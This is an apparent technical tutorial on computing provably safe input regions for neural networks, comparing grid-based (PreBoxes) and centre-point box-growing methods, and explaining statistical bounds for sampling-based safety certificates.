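PreBoxes, which Liu and colleagues presented at the software testing conference ISSTA 2024, finds a union of boxes by guess and check. A fast but unreliable procedure proposes boxes, and a verifier then checks which are safe. We can follow the steps on the two-input network.

PreBoxes adds layers to the end of the network so that it returns a single number, which is positive if the property holds, negative if it fails and zero on the boundary. An "and" becomes a minimum and an "or" becomes a maximum. For parking lot 1, the number is the smallest of y1 − y2, y1 − y3 and y1 − y4, which is positive only if y1 is larger than the other three scores. ACAS Xu chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so for "the advisory is not weak left" we subtract each of the other four scores from the weak-left score and take the largest difference. Combinations of "and"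 and "or" work the same way, so PreBoxes can handle a complicated property in one run, while PREMAP needs a run for each alternative. The two-input network already returns a single number of this kind. PreBoxes requires a strictly positive output, but we will keep counting zero as safe so that the numbers stay round.

The next step splits the input domain into a grid of sub-boxes. If the verifier has not yet found a counterexample in the region, PreBoxes cuts each input's range into equal parts, and the user can choose a different number of parts for each input. If the verifier has found one, PreBoxes places a small box around that point and extends its sides across the whole region. This cuts each input's range into at most three parts and isolates the neighbourhood of the counterexample, which is useful because counterexamples tend to lie close together. We have no counterexample yet for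 the two-input network, so we cut each range into quarters and get 16 sub-boxes.

PreBoxes predicts which sub-boxes are safe by running the network on the corners of each one and on evenly spaced points along its edges. It discards a sub-box if any of these points violates the property and keeps it otherwise. In our example, it keeps 13 sub-boxes and discards the three closest to (1, 1), because each has a corner where x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5.

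A violation on the boundary proves that a sub-box is unsafe, but finding none there does not prove that the inside is safe. For example, a network with four ReLUs can compute |x1 − 0.5| + |x2 − 0.5| − 0.1. On every edge of the unit square, one of the inputs is 0 or 1, so the output is at least 0.4. But the output is negative in a small diamond around the centre, which we would miss even if we tested every point on the boundary. A finite sample can also miss violations on the boundary itself. Our two-input network avoids both problems because its lowest value in any box is always at the upper right corner, but networks in general have no such point to test.

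PreBoxes merges the surviving sub-boxes before sending them to the verifier, because verifying each one separately would be slow and would produce a long list of small boxes. It chooses one input as the priority direction and extends each surviving sub-box backwards along it until it reaches a discarded sub-box or the end of the domain. It then widens the result along the other inputs as far as the surviving sub-boxes allow. Checking every possible merged box would take too long in many dimensions, so PreBoxes builds on the result for the preceding sub-box in the priority direction. With x1 as the priority direction, our 13 sub-boxes merge into the three boxes from the staircase and a narrow strip inside one of them.

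Liu and colleagues state that the merged boxes cover all the surviving sub-boxes, but their published pseudocode does not guarantee this when there are three or more inputs. If a merged box contains a discarded sub-box, the pseudocode drops the merged box without restoring the sub-box from which the merge began. For example, if the survivors in a 4 × 4 grid over two non-priority inputs are the cells on the diagonal and those directly beside it, two cells in the middle end up in no merged box. This can reduce coverage, but it cannot make the result unsafe.

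PreBoxes sends the merged boxes to the verifier α,β-CROWN, starting with the one that contains the most sub-boxes. When a box passes, PreBoxes skips any smaller boxes inside it. When a box fails, PreBoxes can still try the smaller ones. In our example, the verifier first receives the square with nine sub-boxes and then the two rectangles with eight each. All three pass, so PreBoxes skips the strip. It covers 92.9% of the safe area with three verifier calls instead of 13.

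The answer's soundness depends only on the verification step. Splitting, sampling and merging treat the network as a black box and can guess wrongly, but a wrong guess only wastes time or reduces coverage, because a box enters the answer only after the verifier has proved it safe. However, Roy and colleagues warn that verifiers often analyse a network as if it computed with real numbers, although deployed networks normally use floating-point numbers and therefore round. If the output in a verified box comes very close to zero, rounding could still push it below zero.

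A merged box fails if the verifier finds a counterexample or cannot decide. PreBoxes draws random points from each failed box, and if the share of safe points exceeds a threshold, it repeats the whole procedure on that box. It splits a box around the counterexample if the verifier found one, and evenly otherwise.

However, PreBoxes never reconsiders sub-boxes it has discarded after boundary sampling, even if most of their inputs are safe. In our example, two of the three discarded sub-boxes are half safe, and they contain all of the missing 7.1%. More rounds would not help because every merged box has already passed, so we would have to start with a finer grid. A 10 × 10 grid, for example, raises coverage to 97%, and its remaining sub-boxes merge into a staircase of six boxes.

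### Results on four benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested PreBoxes on more than 20 networks, 17 of them from ACAS Xu, with 23 properties in total.

| Benchmark | Task | Neurons | Inputs that vary | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn | Classify points in a plane | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| CartPole | Balance a pole on a cart | 128 | 4 | 2 |
| ACAS Xu | Avoid aircraft collisions | 300 | 5 | 9 |
| NN4Sys | Estimate the size of database results | 1,024–2,048 | 4–6 | 2 |

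They compared it with three other methods. Uniform and NonUniform grow boxes around individual inputs. PreimageAppro is the first version of PREMAP, from *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*. All three work only with properties made of inequalities joined by "and", so the comparisons use such properties.

On ACAS Xu, PreBoxes started with 3,125 sub-boxes, made by splitting each of the five inputs into five parts. PreBoxes and PreimageAppro each had ten minutes per case. The property in each case is that one of the four turns has the highest score, which makes it the network's least preferred advisory.

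| ACAS Xu network | Turn with the highest score | PreBoxes coverage | PreimageAppro coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1_1 | Weak left | 28.3% | 50.1% |
| 1_7 | Weak left | 19.5% | 0% |
| 1_5 | Weak right | 30.5% | 62.7% |
| 1_8 | Weak right | 34.0% | 50.2% |
| 1_2 | Strong left | 6.1% | 0% |
| 1_4 | Strong left | 4.7% | 0% |
| 1_3 | Strong right | 33.4% | 0% |
| 2_8 | Strong right | 26.8% | 0% |

PreimageAppro found nothing in five of the eight cases, but in the other three it covered 1.5 to 2.1 times as much as PreBoxes. Polytopes follow a slanted boundary better than boxes, but PreimageAppro computes them from linear bounds, which may be too loose to prove anything over a large region.

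The CartPole results show the effect of region size more directly. They cover a small domain, which is PreimageAppro's default, and a large one with about 400,000 times the volume. In the small domain, Liu and colleagues gave PreBoxes about as much time as PreimageAppro had needed.

| Property | Domain | PreBoxes | PreimageAppro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push left | Small | 60.2% in 81 s | 75.2% in 81 s |
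| Push right | Small | 33.5% in 20 s | 75.4% in 20 s |
| Push left | Large | 80.5% in 21 s | 0% in 2,131 s |
| Push right | Large | 78.2% in 16 s | 0% in 2,692 s |

Liu and colleagues conclude that PreBoxes is more stable across domain sizes, and it did always return a result. But its high coverage in the large domain is less useful than it looks. The large domain allows velocities of up to 100 in either direction, compared with 1 in the small domain. A controller that keeps the pole upright will mostly encounter states like those in the small domain, which is such a tiny part of the large one that boxes covering 80% of the large domain could exclude it completely. PREMAP has also improved since this comparison, and Zhang and colleagues report that their newer rule for choosing which input to split reaches the same precision in about half the time on average.

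PreBoxes also did better than Uniform and NonUniform. On Syn, with 10,000 sub-boxes and 100 seconds per property, its boxes covered a visibly larger part of the plane than theirs. One of Uniform's boxes crossed several decision boundaries, so it contained inputs that the network puts in other classes. Uniform relies on a verification algorithm that should be sound, so this error suggests a fault in the implementation or the arithmetic.

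For ACAS Xu, Liu and colleagues compared these methods by the average side length of their boxes instead of coverage. Where a comparison was possible, PreBoxes' boxes were 1.6 to 2.0 times as long on average as those from the other methods, and its largest boxes were 1.8 to 2.4 times as long as their largest. Because of numerical errors, there was no average for Uniform in seven of the eight cases or for NonUniform in two. PreBoxes had a limit of 600 seconds, while the other two took more than 700 seconds on average.

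Average side length is a poor measure of size here because distance dominates it. The distance goes up to 60,760 feet, while the two angles each have a range of about 6.3 radians and the two speeds go up to 1,200. A box that spans every distance and speed but has no width in either angle would have an average side length of 12,632 and a volume of zero. In three of the eight cases, PreBoxes' largest box had an average side length of 10,154.1. On a grid with five parts per input, this value corresponds to a box that spans four fifths of the distance range, one fifth of each angle range, all of one speed range and four fifths of the other, and fills only 2.6% of the domain.

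### Complex properties and other networks

None of the competitors could handle properties with "or", so Liu and colleagues ran PreBoxes alone on four such properties of ACAS Xu. They tested two networks for each property, using the full input domain and allowing one hour per case.

| Property | Coverage on two networks |
|---|---|
| "No action" does not have the lowest score | 1.3% and 0.8% |
| Neither strong turn has the lowest score | 40.2% and 7.6% |
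| "No action" or weak left has the lowest score | 37.6% and 5.6% |
| "No action" does not have the highest score | 46.9% and 43.0% |

Liu and colleagues say they were the first to find preconditions for ACAS Xu without fixing any of the five inputs in advance. They call even the low-coverage results non-trivial because the boxes have long sides, but distance dominates the measure of side length. At about 1% coverage, a monitor that accepted only inputs inside these boxes would reject about 99% of the safe volume.

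The NN4Sys networks estimate how many rows a database query will return. One property requires the estimate to stay within a given range, and the other requires it to stay below a threshold. Liu and colleagues let four to six inputs vary. The networks include sigmoid functions, which are curved, as well as ReLUs. PreBoxes can handle any network its verifier supports, because its guessing steps need only the network's outputs.

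| Inputs that vary | Estimate within a range | Estimate below a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.9% in 9 s | 70.1% in 151 s |
| 5 | 98.9% in 36 s | 60.6% in 503 s |
| 6 | 93.1% in 183 s | 55.2% in 1,776 s |

The two columns come from different networks, so the gap between them does not show which property is harder. In both columns, each additional input multiplied the running time by three to five and lowered the coverage. The number of initial sub-boxes grew fivefold with each added input, from 625 to 15,625.

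### Which steps matter

Liu and colleagues counted how many boxes would go to the verifier if PreBoxes stopped after each step of the guessing phase. On CartPole and ACAS Xu, every step reduced the number. They also found that the sub-boxes PreBoxes keeps contain a larger share of safe inputs on average than those it discards. This supports discarding sub-boxes to save time, but the discarded ones can still contain many safe inputs. In two ACAS Xu cases, repeating the procedure on failed boxes raised coverage over three rounds.

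Testing more boundary points improved the predictions on one ACAS Xu network, where Liu and colleagues tried 37, 47 and 57 points per sub-box. With more points, fewer wrong guesses reached the verifier, and coverage increased at first and then levelled off. They describe the settings as the corners plus one, three and five points per edge. But a five-dimensional box has 32 corners and 80 edges, so the totals are only enough to put that many points on five of the edges.

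The choice of verifier also affects coverage. On CartPole, Liu and colleagues tried CROWN and α-CROWN, two incomplete verifiers from the same family, in place of α,β-CROWN. The stronger verifiers proved more of the proposed boxes safe and left less work for later rounds. Coverage counts only boxes that the verifier proves safe, so proposing better boxes increases it only if the verifier can prove them.

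Liu and colleagues name two limitations of PreBoxes. It needs a bounded input domain, which is a mild requirement when the inputs are physical quantities. The more serious limitation is that the work grows quickly with the number of inputs. Splitting each input's range into five parts gives 3,125 sub-boxes for five inputs but almost 10 million for ten, and the number of corners per sub-box rises from 32 to 1,024. For digit images with 784 pixels, each box would have 2^784 corners, so PreBoxes could not test the corners of even one box.

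## How does the choice of centre point limit the box?

One way to avoid PreBoxes' grid is to grow a box around one safe input, the centre point, until a check fails, and then start again from another safe input. This can work on networks with hundreds of inputs, but every box has to contain its centre point, and some centre points leave little room to grow.

### Growing a box by binary search

In the simplest version, the box extends by the same radius in both directions along every input, and we cut off any part outside the domain.

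1. Pick a safe input that no accepted box contains.
2. Set "low" to 0 and "high" to a radius at which the box would fill the domain.
3. Check the box whose radius is halfway between low and high. If it passes, raise low to that radius. If it fails, reduce high to that radius.
4. Repeat step 3 until low and high nearly meet, then accept the box with radius low.
5. Go back to step 1, and stop when the boxes reach the target coverage or time runs out.

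Binary search works because each box contains all the smaller ones around the same point, so the boxes are safe up to some radius and unsafe beyond it. With an incomplete verifier, the accepted box may be smaller than the largest safe one, but it is still safe.

The two-input network is safe where x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5, and the search starts at (0.5, 0.5) with high = 0.5. The first check, at radius 0.25, passes because the coordinates of the upper right corner, (0.75, 0.75), sum to exactly 1.5. The checks at 0.375 and 0.3125 fail, as do all later ones. After ten checks, low is still 0.25 and high is within 0.0005 of it. The number of checks does not depend on the number of inputs, although each check takes longer on a larger network.

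### Four centre points and three ways to grow

The box around (0.5, 0.5) has an area of 0.25, less than half that of the best single box. It stops growing when its upper right corner reaches the slanted boundary, even though there is plenty of safe space below and to the left. The box can use that space if each input has its own radius or if each side moves separately. The table shows the largest area each kind of growth can reach.

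| Centre point | One radius | One radius per input | Each side separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.375, 0.375) | 0.5625 | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5625 |
| (0.9, 0.3) | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

With a single radius for all inputs, the area of the box varies by a factor of 56 depending on the centre point. A separate radius for each input helps only at (0.9, 0.3), where the box can become wide and flat. It makes no difference at (0.5, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.7), because the box still has to extend as far towards the boundary as away from it. Moving each side separately removes that restriction, and the "centre point" no longer has to be at the centre of the box.

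Symmetric growth covers a smaller share of the safe region as the number of inputs rises. Suppose the safe region is a cube with violations on all sides, and we choose the centre point at random inside it. With two inputs, a box with one radius fills 1/6 of the cube on average, and a box with one radius per input fills 1/4. With five inputs, the first box fills 1/252 on average and the second fills 1/32. Moving each side separately recovers the whole cube from any starting point.

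Real safe regions are rarely cubes, so asymmetric growth still depends on the centre point. For example, a box grown from (0.9, 0.3) can't become the two-input network's best box, the square up to 0.75, because the point lies outside that square. The loss is small here, since every safe starting point can reach an area of at least 0.5. The loss is larger for the previous section's network that computes |x1 − 0.5| + |x2 − 0.5| − 0.1, where the violations form a diamond in the middle. The largest safe box there has an area of 0.4, but a box grown from (0.44, 0.44), close to the diamond, can reach only 0.2025.

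The order in which the sides move also affects the size of the box. If we start at (0.5, 0.5) and first push the right side as far as it will go, it reaches x1 = 1. The top side then cannot move above x2 = 0.5, and the box has an area of 0.5. This box is maximal, meaning that no side can move outwards without including a violation, but it is not the largest box that contains the starting point.

### Certified bounds with one radius per input

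*On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Tomioka and Cevher, 2019) introduced a method for finding a separate radius for each input of an image classifier. Binary search no longer works because there is one radius to choose for each input. PreBoxes' competitors Uniform and NonUniform come from this paper.

The method maximises the product of the radii, and therefore the volume of the box, while requiring that the correct class provably keeps the highest score. It tests this condition with linear bounds, which change smoothly with the radii almost everywhere, so it can calculate which radii to increase and which to reduce. Finally, it shrinks all the radii by 1% at a time until the bounds prove the box safe.

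The next table gives their results for handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and house numbers (SVHN). Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and the figures for separate radii are geometric averages. Adversarial training means training a network on images that an attack has altered to cause mistakes.

| Images and training | One radius | One radius per input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (3 layers of 100), normal | 0.0295 | 0.0349 | 1.18 |
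| Digits (3 layers of 100), adversarial | 0.0692 | 0.1678 | 2.43 |
| Clothing, normal | 0.0134 | 0.0141 | 1.05 |
| Clothing, adversarial | 0.0208 | 0.0306 | 1.47 |
| House numbers, normal | 0.0022 | 0.0072 | 3.27 |
| House numbers, adversarial | 0.0054 | 0.0281 | 5.20 |

The ratios compare lengths, so they understate the gain in volume. Increasing all 784 radii by 5% multiplies a box's volume by about 10^17. Still, a radius of 0.0141 is only 1.4% of a pixel's range, and a box that narrow in every direction fills a negligible part of the domain.

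Adversarial training increased the ratio on all three kinds of image. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher explain that the decision boundaries of these networks run almost parallel to some input directions, so the box can extend far in those directions without shrinking much in the others.

They also found that boxes around different images have similar shapes. The cosine similarity between the boxes' radii, which is 1 when two lists of radii are exactly proportional, averaged 0.977 on a normally trained digit network and 0.996 on an adversarially trained one, compared with about 0.75 for random lists. They suggest using this common shape as a starting guess for new images. If a method grows many boxes, keeping the shape fixed would reduce each new box to a binary search on its overall size, though the boxes would lose some volume.

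### MaRVeL's search for maximal boxes

*Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2023) introduces MaRVeL, which moves each side of the box separately. MaRVeL also uses a more precise verifier based on mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which can represent a ReLU exactly with a yes-or-no variable for whether it is active. To save time, it treats at most 200 neurons per layer this way and uses linear bounds for the rest.

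The search starts with a box that contains only the centre point and repeats three steps.

1. The verifier checks the box and returns its weakest points, the inputs at which the correct class has the smallest lead over another class.
2. If the box is safe, MaRVeL takes a small step that increases its size while steering it away from the weakest points.
3. If the box is unsafe, MaRVeL returns to the last safe box and freezes the sides whose movement let in the counterexamples. The other sides can keep moving.

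In an example with two inputs between −1 and 1, the search began at (0.075, 0.93). After 90 steps, its box covered x1 from 0.065 to 0.878 and x2 from 0.649 to 1. The starting point is 0.01 from the left side and about 0.80 from the right side, so a box centred on the starting point with the same left side would be 0.02 wide instead of 0.81. The best box that contains this point has sides about 7% longer on average than the box the search found.

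Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen prove that MaRVeL's boxes are maximal under certain conditions, including an exact verifier and a rule that freezes as few sides as possible. In practice, MaRVeL freezes every side that might be responsible, because the more cautious rules they tried needed many more steps. Within one hour, those rules produced boxes whose average side length was at most 80% of that of MaRVeL's usual boxes.

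On 100 inputs to a small two-dimensional classifier, MaRVeL's boxes had 93% of the optimal average side length, compared with 26% for earlier methods. On seven larger networks, its boxes were on average about five times as long as those of two earlier methods, one by Liu, Tomioka and Cevher and an asymmetric version by Li and colleagues. The table shows the effects of the verifier and the shape separately.

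| Network | Linear bounds, one radius | Linear bounds, one radius per input | Linear bounds, each side | MILP, one radius | MaRVeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware, 100 neurons | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| PDF malware, 200 neurons | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Digits, 100 neurons | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.073 | 0.196 |
| Digits, 200 neurons | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.068 | 0.10 |
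| Clothing, 100 neurons | 0.024 | 0.0295 | 0.029 | 0.066 | 0.191 |
| Clothing, 500 neurons | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 800 neurons | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.047 |

With linear bounds, moving each side separately made almost no difference compared with using one radius per input. Switching to the MILP verifier helped more, as even its boxes with a single radius had longer sides than any the linear bounds could prove. With that verifier, letting MaRVeL move each side separately gave a further gain of 1.3 to 3.1 times. So a flexible shape helps little unless the verifier can prove the larger boxes safe.

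Because of the extra precision, MaRVeL took an average of 34 minutes per box, about 20 times as long as the earlier methods. Stopping at the first unsafe box cut this to 8 minutes but also made the boxes smaller. Computing a precondition made of hundreds of such boxes one at a time would take days.

### Where to place the centre points

Training points are an obvious choice because they tend to lie where the system will operate. But Geng, Wang and colleagues argue in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) that neighbourhoods around known data points are too restrictive to cover unseen test data. Such boxes can also miss rare situations, which may matter most for safety.

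Using random safe inputs as centre points requires no training data. We draw points from the domain and keep those that satisfy the property, so large safe regions receive many centre points and small ones may receive none. Many points also land near a boundary, where symmetric boxes stay small.

Cluster centroids are a compromise between following the data and staying away from boundaries. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) groups labelled inputs with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and then moves each centre to the average of its points. It keeps splitting clusters with mixed labels until every cluster has a single label. The average of a cluster becomes the centre point, and the average distance of its members from that point becomes the radius. DeepSafe does not grow the region beyond this radius. Starting with the densest clusters, it uses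 the complete verifier Reluplex to check whether the network gives the whole region the cluster's label.

On one ACAS Xu network, about 2.7 million labelled inputs produced 7,100 clusters with more than one member. Gopinath and colleagues checked the 40 densest, with a limit of 12 hours each. Reluplex proved 18 of them safe and found counterexamples in six. It proved nine others safe against some wrong labels but reached the time limit on the remaining labels. It gave no result for three more, which leaves four clusters unaccounted for. On handwritten digits, none of the ten densest clusters was completely safe.

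Each DeepSafe region contains the points whose absolute differences from the centroid, summed over all inputs, are at most the radius. These regions are not boxes, and with five inputs each fills only 5% of a ball with the same radius, so a proof leaves most of a round cluster unchecked.

The average of a set of safe inputs (their centroid) can also be a poor centre for a box. For the two-input network, the average of all safe inputs is about (0.45, 0.45), where a box with one radius reaches an area of 0.35. For the network with the diamond of violations, the average is (0.5, 0.5), which is a violation. A method that uses centroids therefore has to check that each one is safe before growing a box from it.

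We could instead choose points far from the decision boundary, where symmetric boxes have the most room, but this favours wide safe regions over narrow ones. The network's output also doesn't reliably indicate distance from the boundary. In the two-input network, f is 0.5 at both (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), but a box with a single radius for all inputs can extend 0.5625 from the first point and only 0.25 from the second. Measuring the distance properly takes a binary search for each candidate point.

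Any of these rules can pick the same region repeatedly, so the procedure above skips points that an accepted box already contains. Suppose we have accepted the square up to 0.75 and next choose (0.9, 0.3). The largest box that contains this point has an area of 0.54, but only 0.09 of that lies outside the square. The smaller box with x1 up to 1 and x2 up to 0.5 adds 0.125, and the symmetric box, with an area of 0.12, adds 0.10. After the first box, we should therefore maximise the newly covered volume instead of the size of the box.

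Growing boxes around points and splitting a grid can find different safe inputs. On the Syn benchmark, Liu and colleagues note that some boxes Uniform and NonUniform grew around points included inputs that PreBoxes missed, even though PreBoxes covered more of the plane.

### Replacing the verifier with random samples

DeepSafe, MaRVeL and the method of Liu, Tomioka and Cevher all rely on a verifier. Gopinath and colleagues propose testing their regions instead in future work, which would scale better but give up the formal guarantee. We can build such a method from the parts above by choosing an uncovered safe input, growing a box around it and checking the box with random samples each time. A box passes if no sampled point violates the property. This only requires running the network, so it avoids long verification times.

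A test based on samples can accept a box that is too large. Around (0.5, 0.5), a radius of 0.3 gives a box in which 1.4% of the area violates the property. A test with 100 random points misses all of these violations about a quarter of the time, and the binary search then tries a larger radius. The accepted box is also more likely than a randomly chosen one to have passed by luck, because the search selected it for passing. We therefore need either fresh samples for a final test or a sample size that accounts for the search. *Probabilistic Verification of Black Box Systems* (Blohm, 2025) derives such sample sizes for specifications learned from data.

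## What does a guarantee from random samples say?

If every random sample from a box satisfies the property, we can calculate an upper limit on the box's violation rate at a chosen confidence level. The calculation is short if we fix the box before drawing the samples. It needs corrections if we test many boxes or use the samples to choose the box.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a fraction p of a box's volume violates the property. A uniformly random point from the box passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent points all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is greater than ε, this probability is below (1 − ε)^n. To keep the chance of wrongly accepting such a box at or below δ, we need (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, which gives

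n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the right-hand side is 298.07, so 299 samples are enough. If all 299 pass, we have 95% confidence that at most 1% of the box violates the property. For 99% confidence, we need 459 samples.

| Limit on the violation rate (ε) | 95% confidence | 99% | 99.9% | 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 66 | 132 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 | 13,809 |

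When ε is small, n is close to ln(1/δ)/ε. Making ε ten times smaller therefore takes ten times as many samples, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% takes fewer than five times as many.

The formula doesn't include the size of the network or the number of inputs, because the test only records whether each point passes. So 299 samples are enough for both our two-input network and an image classifier that takes 784 pixels, although each run of the larger network takes longer.

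However, violations that fill only 1% of the volume can span most of each input's range when there are many inputs. If they fill a smaller box in one corner, that box can span 10% of each input's range with two inputs, 40% with five and 99.4% with 784.

### Wilks's tolerance limits

The same argument also gives information about the network's output. It goes back to the statistician Samuel Wilks, who in 1942 studied tolerance limits, which contain at least a stated share of a population. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues apply his result to networks that return a single number, where the property is that this number is not negative.

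Let q be the value that a fraction ε of the box's outputs fall below. The smallest of n sampled outputs is at least q only if every sample misses that lowest fraction, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^n. So with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^n, at most a fraction ε of the box gives an output below the smallest sampled output. If that smallest output is zero or more, we get the zero-failure bound again.

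In Wilks's version, the share x of the box whose outputs lie above the sampled minimum is random, with density n·x^(n−1). The probability that this share is at least R = 1 − ε is the integral of the density from R to 1, which is 1 − R^n. Blohm proves the equivalent result for the sampled maximum, but the sample-size formula in his lemma has ln(1/δ) where the proof requires ln δ. This makes the required sample size negative, so any sample would appear large enough.

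Wilks's result can also show a safety margin. For the two-input network f = 0.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), on the box where both inputs lie between 0 and 0.75, the smallest of 299 sampled outputs is typically about 0.05. If it is exactly 0.05, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the box gives an output below 0.05. The true share is 0.2%.

The result does not limit how far the remaining outputs can fall below the sampled minimum. Here the true minimum is 0, but another network could return −1,000 on a small part of its box and pass the same test. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out this limitation and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of minima and maxima, to bound the difference between the sampled minimum and the true one.

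### What the confidence refers to

The box where both inputs lie between 0 and 0.8 has a violation rate of 0.78%, so it passes 299 tests with probability 0.9922^299, or about 9.6%. If it passes, the claim "at most 1% of this box violates the property" is true, even though the point (0.8, 0.8) is unsafe. The next table compares it with other square boxes that start at (0, 0).

| Upper end of both inputs | Violation rate | Chance of passing 299 tests | Is "at most 1%" true? |
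|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.76 | 0.03% | 90% | Yes |
| 0.78 | 0.30% | 41% | Yes |
| 0.80 | 0.78% | 9.6% | Yes |
| 0.82 | 1.46% | 1.2% | No |
| 0.85 | 2.77% | 0.02% | No |

The 95% describes the procedure, not any single box. If the claim about a box is false, the procedure has less than a 5% chance of certifying that box. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) states its guarantees the same way, with the confidence referring to the random draw of the data.

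Even with this guarantee, more than 5% of certified boxes can exceed the limit. Suppose we test 1,000 boxes, of which ten are completely safe and 990 have a violation rate of 1.46%. All ten safe boxes pass, and so do about 12 of the others. More than half of the certificates are false, even though each test worked as intended.

To give a probability for a particular box, we would have to say in advance how common each violation rate is among the candidates. If every rate from 0 to 100% were equally likely, a box that passed 299 tests would have a 95.1% chance of meeting the limit. In the example with 1,000 boxes, the chance is about 45%.

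When samples are drawn uniformly, all these rates measure shares of volume, so they may be poor estimates of the rates for inputs that a system receives in use or that an attacker chooses.

### Allowing some failures

The zero-failure test rejects many boxes that meet the limit. At ε = 1%, a box needs a violation rate of about 0.035% or less to pass nine times out of ten. We can accept more of these boxes by drawing more samples and allowing a few failures.

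If the violation rate is ε, the probability of at most k failures in n samples is the sum of C(n, j)·ε^j·(1 − ε)^(n−j) for j from 0 to k, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. We need enough samples to bring this sum down to δ. With k = 0, the sum is (1 − ε)^n, the zero-failure bound.

| Failures allowed | Samples for ε = 1% at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
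| 2 | 628 |
| 5 | 1,049 |
| 10 | 1,693 |

We can also fix the number of samples, count the failures and solve the same equation for ε. Paccagnan and colleagues present it this way. Two failures in 299 samples, for example, give an upper limit of about 2.1%.

We can't change the plan after seeing a failure. Suppose a box fails once in the first 299 tests, and we continue to 473 tests and accept it if there are no more failures. A box with a violation rate of 1% then has two chances to pass, which raises its total probability of passing to about 7.6%.

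Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler formula. With n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) samples, the observed failure rate is within ε of the true rate with confidence 1 − δ, whatever the true rate is. For ε = 1% and 95% confidence, that is 18,445 samples, compared with 299 for the zero-failure test. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses this inequality to show how many samples are enough to estimate how often a network is not robust.

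The difference arises because Hoeffding's formula has to hold for true rates near 50%, where counts vary most, as well as for rates near zero. For the box up to 0.8, its one-sided version would need about 313,000 samples to show that the rate is below 1%, even if the observed rate equaled the true 0.78%. With the exact formula, about 16,000 samples give this box a 90% chance of certification.

*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) compares the two kinds of bound on a network with four inputs and two layers of ten neurons. The task was to check, with 99.9% confidence, that the output stays within 20,000 of the origin with probability 99.9%. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which has the same sample-size formula as Hoeffding's but covers every threshold at once, required 3,800,452 samples. Scenario optimisation required 12,510. In this task, scenario optimisation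 takes the largest sampled distance, so Wilks's formula would apply and require only 6,905.

The larger sample gave a much tighter result. Both methods confirmed the original limit of 20,000 and were then used to find a smaller one. DKW reduced it to about 767, and scenario optimisation to about 16,221. They differ because the input distribution occasionally produces extreme values, which make the largest sample very large. The two limits also carry different guarantees. The DKW estimate can be wrong by 0.1 percentage points, so its smaller limit is only guaranteed to hold with probability 99.8%.

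### Testing many boxes

A precondition usually consists of many boxes, and every test is another chance to accept a bad one. If we test 100 boxes with 299 samples each, and every box has a violation rate just above 1%, the chance of falsely certifying at least one is 99.4%.

The usual correction divides δ by the number of tests. The probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so if each of 100 tests has an error probability of 0.05%, the probability of at least one error is at most 5%. Each box then needs ln(0.0005)/ln(0.99) samples, which rounds up to 757. The number of samples per box grows slowly with the number of boxes, to 1,215 for 10,000 boxes and 1,673 for a million.

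We have to correct for every box we test, including those we reject. If we correct for only the five or so of the 100 bad boxes above that we expect to pass, we take 459 samples per box, and the chance of at least one false certificate is 63%. Correcting for all 100 takes 757 samples per box and lowers that chance to 4.8%.

The safety guarantee that Marzari, Corsi and colleagues prove for their method ε-ProVe has this problem. They calculate the sample size from the number of regions the method classifies as safe or the number it classifies as unsafe, whichever is larger, without counting regions that it tests and then splits. This may matter little in practice. Their experiments used 3,500 samples per region, with a limit of 0.5% and a joint confidence of 99.9%. By the union bound, that is enough for about 41,600 tests, including tests of regions that the method later splits.

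If we don't know the number of tests in advance, we can give the k-th test an error allowance of δ/(k(k + 1)). These allowances add up to at most δ however many tests we run. At 95% joint confidence, the first test needs 368 samples and the hundredth needs 1,216.

The binary search for a box's radius also consists of many tests. Ten checks for each of 100 boxes make 1,000 tests with 986 samples each, almost a million samples in total. To use fewer samples, we can run the search with as few as we like, treat its result as a guess and test only the final box with fresh samples. Then only 100 tests count, with 757 samples each. If a final box fails, shrinking it and trying again counts as another test.

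### Overlapping boxes

Even if every box in a precondition has a violation rate below 1%, their union can have a rate above 1%.

| Range of x1 | Range of x2 | Area | Area of violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.005 | 0.78% |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.005 | 0.83% |
| 0 to 0.6 | 0 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.005 | 0.83% |
| Union of the three | | 0.88 | 0.015 | 1.70% |

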